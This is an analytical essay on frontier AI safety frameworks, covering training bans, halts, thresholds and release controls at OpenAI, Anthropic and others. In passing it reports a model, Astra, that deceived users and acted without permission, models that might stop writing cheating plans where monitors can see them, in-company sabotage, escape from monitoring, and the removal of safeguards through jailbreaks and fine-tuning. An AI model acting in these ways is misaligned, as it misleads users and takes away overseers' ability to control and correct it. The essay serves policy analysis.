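# Bans on training specific AI capabilities in safety frameworks and law

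## What a ban on training a capability is, and where else a capability can be restricted

A training ban forbids an AI developer from training a named capability into a model, whatever safeguards the developer has. A capability here is anything a model can do once someone gets it to try, such as finding flaws in software or planning a virology experiment. Explicit bans are rare. The large developers publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, on the severe risks of their most capable models. These policies seldom rule out a dangerous capability and mostly list the protections it requires before the model reaches customers.

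A model might, for example, be able to help make a pathogen more dangerous by advising on changes that let a virus spread more easily between people. Much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives an example of this difficulty: the knowledge of biological sequences that lets a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen.

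### From training data to release

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers, starting with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of data, most of it text. Developers do not choose the resulting abilities one by one. For example, a model that gets better at predicting virology papers also learns some virology.

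Reinforcement learning comes later in training. The model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. People sometimes do the scoring, but often a grader does. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a grader as a language model that reads the transcript of an attempt and produces a score that feeds into the reward. Developers use reinforcement learning both to make a model better at hard tasks such as coding and to shape its conduct, including which requests it refuses.

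Whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further. The developer holds them first, and any use of the model by its staff during that period is internal use. Release means making the model available outside the company through a product, a programming interface or published weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

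The word "deployment" is ambiguous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own code has already deployed it. A promise to do something "before deployment" can therefore mean before internal use or before release, which may happen on quite different dates.

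### Unable or unwilling

A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a virus more transmissible may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have been trained to decline. The two cases look the same to an ordinary user.

Attackers can bypass or remove a model's safeguards. One way to bypass them is prompt injection, which means feeding the model inputs designed to get around them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that developers reported for models released up to July 2025. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, can remove safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, so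 someone can undo it by fine-tuning the model on harmful virology.

A capability can also spread through distillation, in which one model learns from data that another model produced. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can learn advanced capabilities this way without inheriting the original model's safeguards.

Training a model to refuse requests is different from banning the training of a capability. If anything, a refusal suggests that the model may have the capability, since a developer trains a model to refuse pathogen requests because it believes, or cannot exclude, that the model could help with them. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies could not rule out through their own tests that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

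The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction in its taxonomy, which sorts safeguards against biological misuse by function. Capability limitation alters the weights or the training process so that the model lacks the harmful knowledge or ability. Behavioural alignment shapes the model's responses and decisions so that it does not use a dangerous capability. The other categories operate around the model. Detection and intervention monitors the model's inputs and outputs, access control determines who may use which functions, and ecosystem measures help governments and other outside bodies defend themselves.

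Under capability limitation the brief lists four techniques. For pathogens they would look roughly like this:

- Data filtering removes detailed protocols for engineering pathogens from the training data.
- Targeted unlearning tries to strip out dangerous virology after the model has learned it, while keeping general biology.
- Distillation, here in the developer's own hands, produces a specialised model that is good at medical diagnosis, say, and lacks the knowledge needed for weapons.
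- False learning trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions, so that a would-be attacker's synthesis fails. The obvious risk is that it misleads honest researchers too.

The Forum also marked which techniques its members' frameworks mentioned as of July 2025. All of the frameworks mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, both of which assume that the model has the capability. No capability-limitation technique appeared in every framework. Data filtering and unlearning appeared in some, and the brief classes distillation and false learning as experimental or merely proposed. A mention in a framework is weak evidence of what a company does.

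Capability limitation is a set of techniques that a developer can choose to apply to one model and not the next, for example by filtering virology papers out of the training data. A training ban would remove that choice but wouldn't specify which technique to use. Read strictly, a ban would be broken by a developer that trains a capability into a model and then tries to remove it through unlearning, even if the released model no longer appears to have the capability. The strict reading also has a practical basis, since the Forum says that others may be able to reverse unlearning with relatively modest effort.

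### Five places to put a rule

A developer makes several decisions between collecting data and selling a product, and a rule about pathogens could apply to each. The wording below is illustrative.

| Point of decision | A rule on help with making a pathogen more dangerous |
|---|---|
| Training data | Remove protocols for enhancing pathogens, and papers that report them, from everything the model trains on. |
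| Training objective | Never reward the model for success at a task that involves making a pathogen more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat. |
| Continuing a run | Test saved copies of the model during training. If one gives real help with enhancing a pathogen, stop the run. |
| Internal use | No employee may use the model for work on pathogens, except a named team that tests it on isolated machines. |
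| Release | The public version refuses such requests and a filter checks its outputs. Vetted laboratories may apply for fuller access. The weights stay inside the company. |

Ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed nine processes for developers to consider, including auditing training data and removing whatever was likely to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. A rule about data restricts what a model is trained on, while a training ban restricts what the resulting model can do. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that capabilities of concern can emerge from combinations of seemingly benign material, so a developer could fully comply with a data rule and still produce a model with a dangerous capability.

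The objective in pretraining is to predict text on any subject, so a developer controls what a model learns about a particular subject mainly by choosing the data. In reinforcement learning, the developer must choose or generate the tasks and decide what counts as success. A company that builds exercises in enhancing viruses and rewards good answers has clearly trained for that capability. Most cases will be less clear. For example, a model rewarded for planning ordinary laboratory work may also get better at planning dangerous work. OpenAI describes a similar effect in computer security, where a model that learns from many harmless coding outputs may pick up skills that also help an attacker.

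In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the proposal also calls for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for the ability to pause a run or roll it back to an earlier copy of the weights. A training ban would need something like rollback, because stopping a run still leaves the company with a saved model that can already do the forbidden thing.

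Rules about internal use and release limit who can reach a capability but leave it in the model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and had pushed ahead on tasks without permission. According to the press report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Retraining was a reasonable remedy because the problem was the model's conduct. If the problem had been skill with pathogens, cancelling the release would have kept that skill from the public but left it in the weights, where a thief or a careless insider could still get at it. The UK government said in 2023 that simply developing a high-risk system may lead to harm if the system leaks, is stolen or does damage in internal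 use.

### Halts, pauses and bans on methods

A development halt is a temporary stop to training until stated safeguards are in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes developers' commitments to stop if a capability of concern emerges before the appropriate mitigations are ready. OpenAI carried out such a halt in the summer of 2026. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, pending smaller-scale training and tests of the safeguards.

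That halt did not put any cyber capability off limits. Under an equivalent rule for pathogens, a developer would stop training when the model started to give dangerous help, then resume after securing the weights and building the filters. A training ban stays in force even if safeguards improve, although whoever made the rule could repeal it.

A general pause stops the training of more capable models without singling out any capability. It would prevent new help with pathogens, but also new help with translation and tax returns. Something fairly close was requested in September 2026, when, according to Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. The request is a cross between a general pause and a development halt, because it covers one company and has a condition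 for ending. It does not name a capability that OpenAI may never train.

A ban on a training method is the easiest of these to confuse with a training ban, because it also forbids something outright during training. OpenAI's rule about graders is the clearest current example. Modern reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring these steps for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. This works only while the steps remain informative. If a grader lowers a model's score because the model wrote that it plans to cheat on a test, training may teach the model to stop cheating, but it may equally teach the model to stop writing the plan down.

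OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 hold that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They also do not put any subject matter off limits, so a developer could follow this rule and still reward a model for designing a more transmissible virus.

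A method ban has the practical advantage that a developer can check compliance by looking at the training set-up to see whether the grader received the reasoning. Developers still make mistakes. Redwood Research notes that graders had access to the chain of thought in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic accidentally exposed it in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its own lapses by building an automatic detector and scanning past runs. The training set-up doesn't show compliance with a ban on pathogen help in the same way. Someone would have to test what the model can do, and poor performance by the model might only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

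A ban on a training method can also fail because the outcome it is meant to prevent can come about in other ways. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two rough indicators of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor: how much it can do without writing its reasoning out, and how far it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased what models could do without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Keeping graders away from the chain of thought therefore addresses only one of several causes. Similarly, if a developer agreed never to use virology tasks in reinforcement learning, as part of a method ban aimed at pathogens, pretraining could still produce a model that is good at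 virology.

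## How frontier safety frameworks are built

Most frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place before a named next step, which may be release, internal use or further training.

In a typical rule, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against what people could do with the tools available in 2021.

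### The parts of an if-then commitment

A commitment like this starts from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear weapons on a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework, so a model could become extremely good at political persuasion without crossing any of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI now handles persuasion through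 usage rules and monitoring.

The capability threshold sets how capable a model must be before the commitment applies. OpenAI uses two levels: a High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help novices with known pathogens. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human involvement.

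Those biology thresholds describe an ability, but a threshold can also describe an effect. OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has, for several months, cut the time needed for a generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, defines its threshold for automated AI research partly by what models can do and partly by whether progress has sped up dramatically. A developer can test a saved copy of a model for an ability during training, but an effect on the pace of research may only show up after staff have used the finished model for months, which is too late for a rule meant to stop that model's training.

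Someone then has to measure the capability. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to draw out dangerous help. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI still treats the measured capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better results from a finished model.

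A commitment to halt training can't do much if these tests happen only after training is over. OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but it tests a copy during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Under the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic used to carry out a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in advance, in high detail, which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

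That vagueness reflects the difficulty of judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold that then applied, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. OpenAI handles the same uncertainty by sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot show otherwise. It describes this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements.

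Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Against malicious users, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI lists data filtering and unlearning, along with refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks, as possible support for the first argument, but does not require them. In its 2025 change log, OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability." Anyone who wants a training ban has to believe that, for at least one capability, reducing risk does require it.

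How sure the developer must be is a weak point. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so that the document isn't much of a commitment. The objection seems right to me as a matter of drafting, though

 a numerical standard would be hard to apply when nobody can yet measure the risk with any precision.

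The last part is the decision-maker. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster", but the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and any resulting plans are adequate.

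A developer can also change the rule. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes followed lapses. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That argument may well be right, but the change shows how easily a company can loosen its own rule.

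### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The if-then commitments differ most in what happens when a safeguard is missing. OpenAI attaches different consequences to its two levels:

| Capability | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
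| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI included the risk of misalignment under cybersecurity because a skilled model might break out of the systems that confine and monitor it.

OpenAI promises to "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but it may continue training them in the meantime if it has appropriate security around them. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

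OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development rather than a ban on training, but the wording leaves unclear when the halt ends. OpenAI must stop "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets the company resume training as soon as it has written the standard down. OpenAI probably means that the safeguards must be working, because the framework elsewhere requires Critical systems to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

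OpenAI has since had to apply the clause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and it paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It evidently interpreted the framework as allowing work on the model that met those controls.

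OpenAI may lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

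Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI expected then to update it again before any model reached Critical, but had not done so by the time of the Astra announcement. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its proposed safety documentation for training runs.

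In the meantime, OpenAI has added at least one training condition that is not in the framework. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning that involves tools if the model's general capability is at least that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold in biology or any other tracked area.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts less weight on training. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers somewhat smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its top tier for biology uses almost the same words as the Critical level but does not instruct OpenAI to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable,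 OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use. This implies that OpenAI could withhold approval for more training, but the passage does not require it to do so.

### Anthropic's reports, roadmap and conditional delays

The second version of Anthropic's framework went further than OpenAI's High level. The company's change log describes it as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The third version, from February 2026, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals could set the pace.

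Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the model's weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security at around the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers.

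Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones against helping with known weapons, and will extend them to more kinds of use. The existing protections, called ASL-3, include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, and security for the model weights. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It explicitly declines to commit unilaterally to the industry-wide standard.

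Anthropic now implements much of the policy through two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover the evidence on each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

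At least one external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

Anthropic retains two commitments to delay development. The first applies if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it has made a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

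Both commitments depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets that definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research. Because the definition does not include skill at biology, a model could cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons without triggering either commitment to delay.

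In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. In the current text, it also promises that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is useful as a statement of intent, but an outsider could not use it to show that Anthropic had broken a rule by continuing to train.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of three other large developers also put most of their conditions on release. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. If a model reached a misuse level, the company would release it only after an internal governance body judged the safety case adequate. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

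Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was closer to OpenAI's. If a model gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack but not enough to carry it out, Meta rated the risk as high and would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta rated the risk as critical and would stop development. A capability that people could already get elsewhere might not count as "uniquely" enabling an attack.

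xAI put a number on release in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. This measures how often a model complies with a dangerous request, so a model that knew far more virology than its predecessor could still pass if it refused reliably.

### One model under three frameworks

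Suppose a developer plans sixty days of reinforcement learning. A copy of the model saved on day 30 can help a novice make a known pathogen, and a copy saved on day 45 can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. Suppose too, optimistically, that the developer tests both copies promptly and reads the results correctly.

Under OpenAI's version 2, the model reaches High on day 30. Training may continue if the security controls are in place, but OpenAI may not release the model until it has safeguards against misuse. If the company forecasts that the model will reach Critical, it must also add safeguards during development. The model reaches Critical on day 45, and OpenAI must then halt further development unless it has already specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. If OpenAI had waited to test the model until just before release, the run would have finished on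 day 60 and the halt would apply only to later development.

Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the model crosses the threshold for known weapons on day 30 and the threshold for novel weapons by about day 45. Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 protections and then extend them to more kinds of use. It would not have to stop training unless the model is also highly capable, as Anthropic defines it, and one of the two conditions about competitors holds. Under the second version, Anthropic would have had to stop training as soon as the model needed safeguards that the company did not have.

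The public might not hear about the model for some time either. Anthropic must include an unreleased model in its Risk Reports only if staff are using it and it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. A model that poses only greater biological risk need not be included until it is released. But a model this good at biology would probably be good at research as well, so the gap may be narrower in practice.

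Under Meta's 2025 framework, the help the model could give novices on day 30 would probably count as high risk, which blocks release but allows training to continue. On day 45, Meta would have to stop development if it concluded that the model uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack and that the company could not mitigate the risk. If another company's model could already do the same, or if Meta believed that restricting access would mitigate the risk enough, the run could continue to day 60.

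None of these frameworks names a capability that the developer may never train. About the most alarming capability they describe is designing and synthesising a new pathogen with no human help, and even a model that could do this would lead at most to a halt with conditions for ending it.

### How the frameworks score

METR's comparison of published policies treats commitments to stop deployment and commitments to stop development as separate elements. The distinction is useful because a company can make a firm promise about release while saying very little about when it would stop training.

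In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how well the frameworks identify, analyse and treat risks, and how well they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

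These scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's 2026 changes. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. This was one of the most widespread gaps, and it bears directly on training.

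## Why the frameworks mostly act at release

If companies seldom specify when they would stop training, careless drafting is only part of the reason. There is also a substantive case for putting the conditions on release. Pieced together from developers' policies and the debate about them, it has five premises:

1. Nobody can misuse a model without access to it.
2. A developer can control access.
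3. A developer does not know what a model can do until it has trained the model.
4. Dangerous capabilities are dual use, so a model without them is worth less to defenders and scientists.
5. A developer that stops training alone loses its lead without removing the risk.

On this argument, a developer should train the model, find out what it can do, and then decide who may use it and on what terms. The argument depends most on the claims about access. If those were false, the rest would show only that restricting training has serious drawbacks, not that release is safe.

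### Misuse needs access

Someone planning an attack with a virus gets nothing from a model he cannot query. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It considered the danger from known chemical and biological weapons to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to make this possible than theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not affect the risk much.

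This argument depends on how many people can use the model. If one person in a million would try to make a pathogen with a model's help, a product with a hundred million users would have about a hundred such users, while a model available only to two hundred employees would almost certainly have none.

In the same passage, Anthropic noted an exception for its automated AI research threshold, where the danger generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which requires neither stolen weights nor an outside user. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made sabotage a separate category of risk and predicted that it would arise first within AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model can also do damage during training, before any rule about release applies.

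A defender of release rules can answer that employees are users too, so a developer can restrict their access by similar means. Anthropic recommends roughly this to the industry, suggesting measures such as code review, monitoring and internal barriers. For the most capable models, it wants controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. The answer is reasonable, but it stretches the meaning of release considerably, since such controls have to operate from the moment the company first uses the model.

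### Access can be controlled

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for controlling access to more dangerous models. Most customers would get the standard safeguards, and partners could get looser ones only after Anthropic had checked their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Separate models called classifiers would score each exchange for danger as it happened, and the output classifier would update its score as the answer appeared. A model that needs little compute would later scan the traffic again and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would quickly retrain the classifiers against it. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

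Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and judged the following February that they had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company. This is a self-assessment, but it is still the best evidence for this premise because the protections operate in a commercial product. The jailbreak figures that Bengio and colleagues collected are evidence against the premise. Anthropic also declines to guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

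Theft is harder to deal with, because a classifier on the company's servers can't restrict how a stolen copy of the weights is used elsewhere. Level five, the highest on RAND's security scale, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that this level is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

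The argument that security only has to match the likely attacker works well for known weapons, because a novice with a biology degree isn't going to break into a data centre. It works much less well for novel weapons, where the worry is a well-funded team with expert staff, which is also better placed to steal weights or pay for a jailbreak. Anthropic recommends level-four security against such teams, but since version 3.0 it has promised this only if its rivals adopt it too or Anthropic has a clear lead. The premise is therefore strongest for known weapons, the less severe of the two biological threats.

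### A developer finds out what a model can do by training it

Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, the highest of which cover existing pathogens. In 2023, Anthropic pointed out that its own higher levels covered systems nobody had yet built. It compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight.

The company's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level, so that it would not reach that level unexpectedly. A year later, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It replaced the figure with informal estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might later need numerical predictions. If a developer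 cannot tell whether the next, larger model will be dangerous, a rule against training dangerous models has to rely largely on guesswork. Models can also develop capabilities that nobody set out to train.

Testing a finished model may not settle how risky it is either. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anyone who opposes restricting training because the risk is unknown therefore has the same reason to distrust decisions about release.

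Anthropic has applied the safeguards whenever it cannot tell whether a model needs them. This is a decent approach because false alarms do much less harm at release than during training. An unnecessary classifier uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, whereas an unnecessary halt to training might delay a developer by months. But the developer may know only a little more about the model at release than it did during training.

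Even this cautious approach needs measurement to keep up with capabilities. Chris Painter of METR described Anthropic as moving into triage because methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also reports a concern that giving up fixed thresholds would allow a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

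Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a company that deliberately rewards a model for enhancing viruses, because the company knows what it is trying to teach.

### Dangerous capabilities are also useful

When Anthropic announced its first policy, it wrote that the safety levels had to balance targeting catastrophic risk against incentivizing beneficial applications. These aims conflict where legitimate and harmful uses overlap, as in the Frontier Model Forum's vaccine example. The overlap is even greater in computer security, because a defender looking for flaws in a network does much the same work as an intruder.

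Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include exemptions for trusted users whom the classifiers would otherwise block, which is some evidence of legitimate demand for the blocked material. A developer that restricts a capability only at release can still offer it to a vaccine laboratory while withholding it from the public, but it cannot do so if it never trains the capability.

However, the exemptions can also support the opposite conclusion, because they suggest that few enough people need the fullest version of a dangerous capability for a developer to vet them. The developer could train a specialised model for those users and leave the capability out of the model it sells to everyone else. A developer would reply that two models cost more than one and that the specialised model would still be worth stealing. A developer who replies this way concedes that most customers would lose little if the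 capability can be removed without damaging the model's general knowledge of biology.

How much people would lose from a training ban must depend on the capability. Thousands of laboratories could use help troubleshooting a protein experiment, but very few people have a legitimate use for help making a known virus spread more easily. Dual use is a weak argument against banning a capability that narrow.

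### Stopping alone and the pledge of 2023

The claim that a developer gains nothing by stopping alone has changed policy more than any other argument. Anthropic initially made something close to a promise to stop even if other developers continued.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, delay the deployment of new ones, or both, whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In the announcement, Anthropic said that this implicitly required a temporary pause in training more powerful models. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said that the company was adopting the protocols unilaterally.

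The pledge was to halt development, and it covered scaling in general. Anthropic never promised to keep a particular capability out of its models for good. It also did not fully specify what would end a halt. It had not written the safeguards for its fourth level, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research, such as inspecting a model's internal workings to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. A halt could therefore have lasted until that research succeeded.

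Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published with the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the exception through successive versions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

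From then on, a rival's behaviour could in principle release Anthropic from the pledge, though few people outside the company seem to have read it that way. The May 2025 version still had a section on when Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research. It added that this situation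 "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

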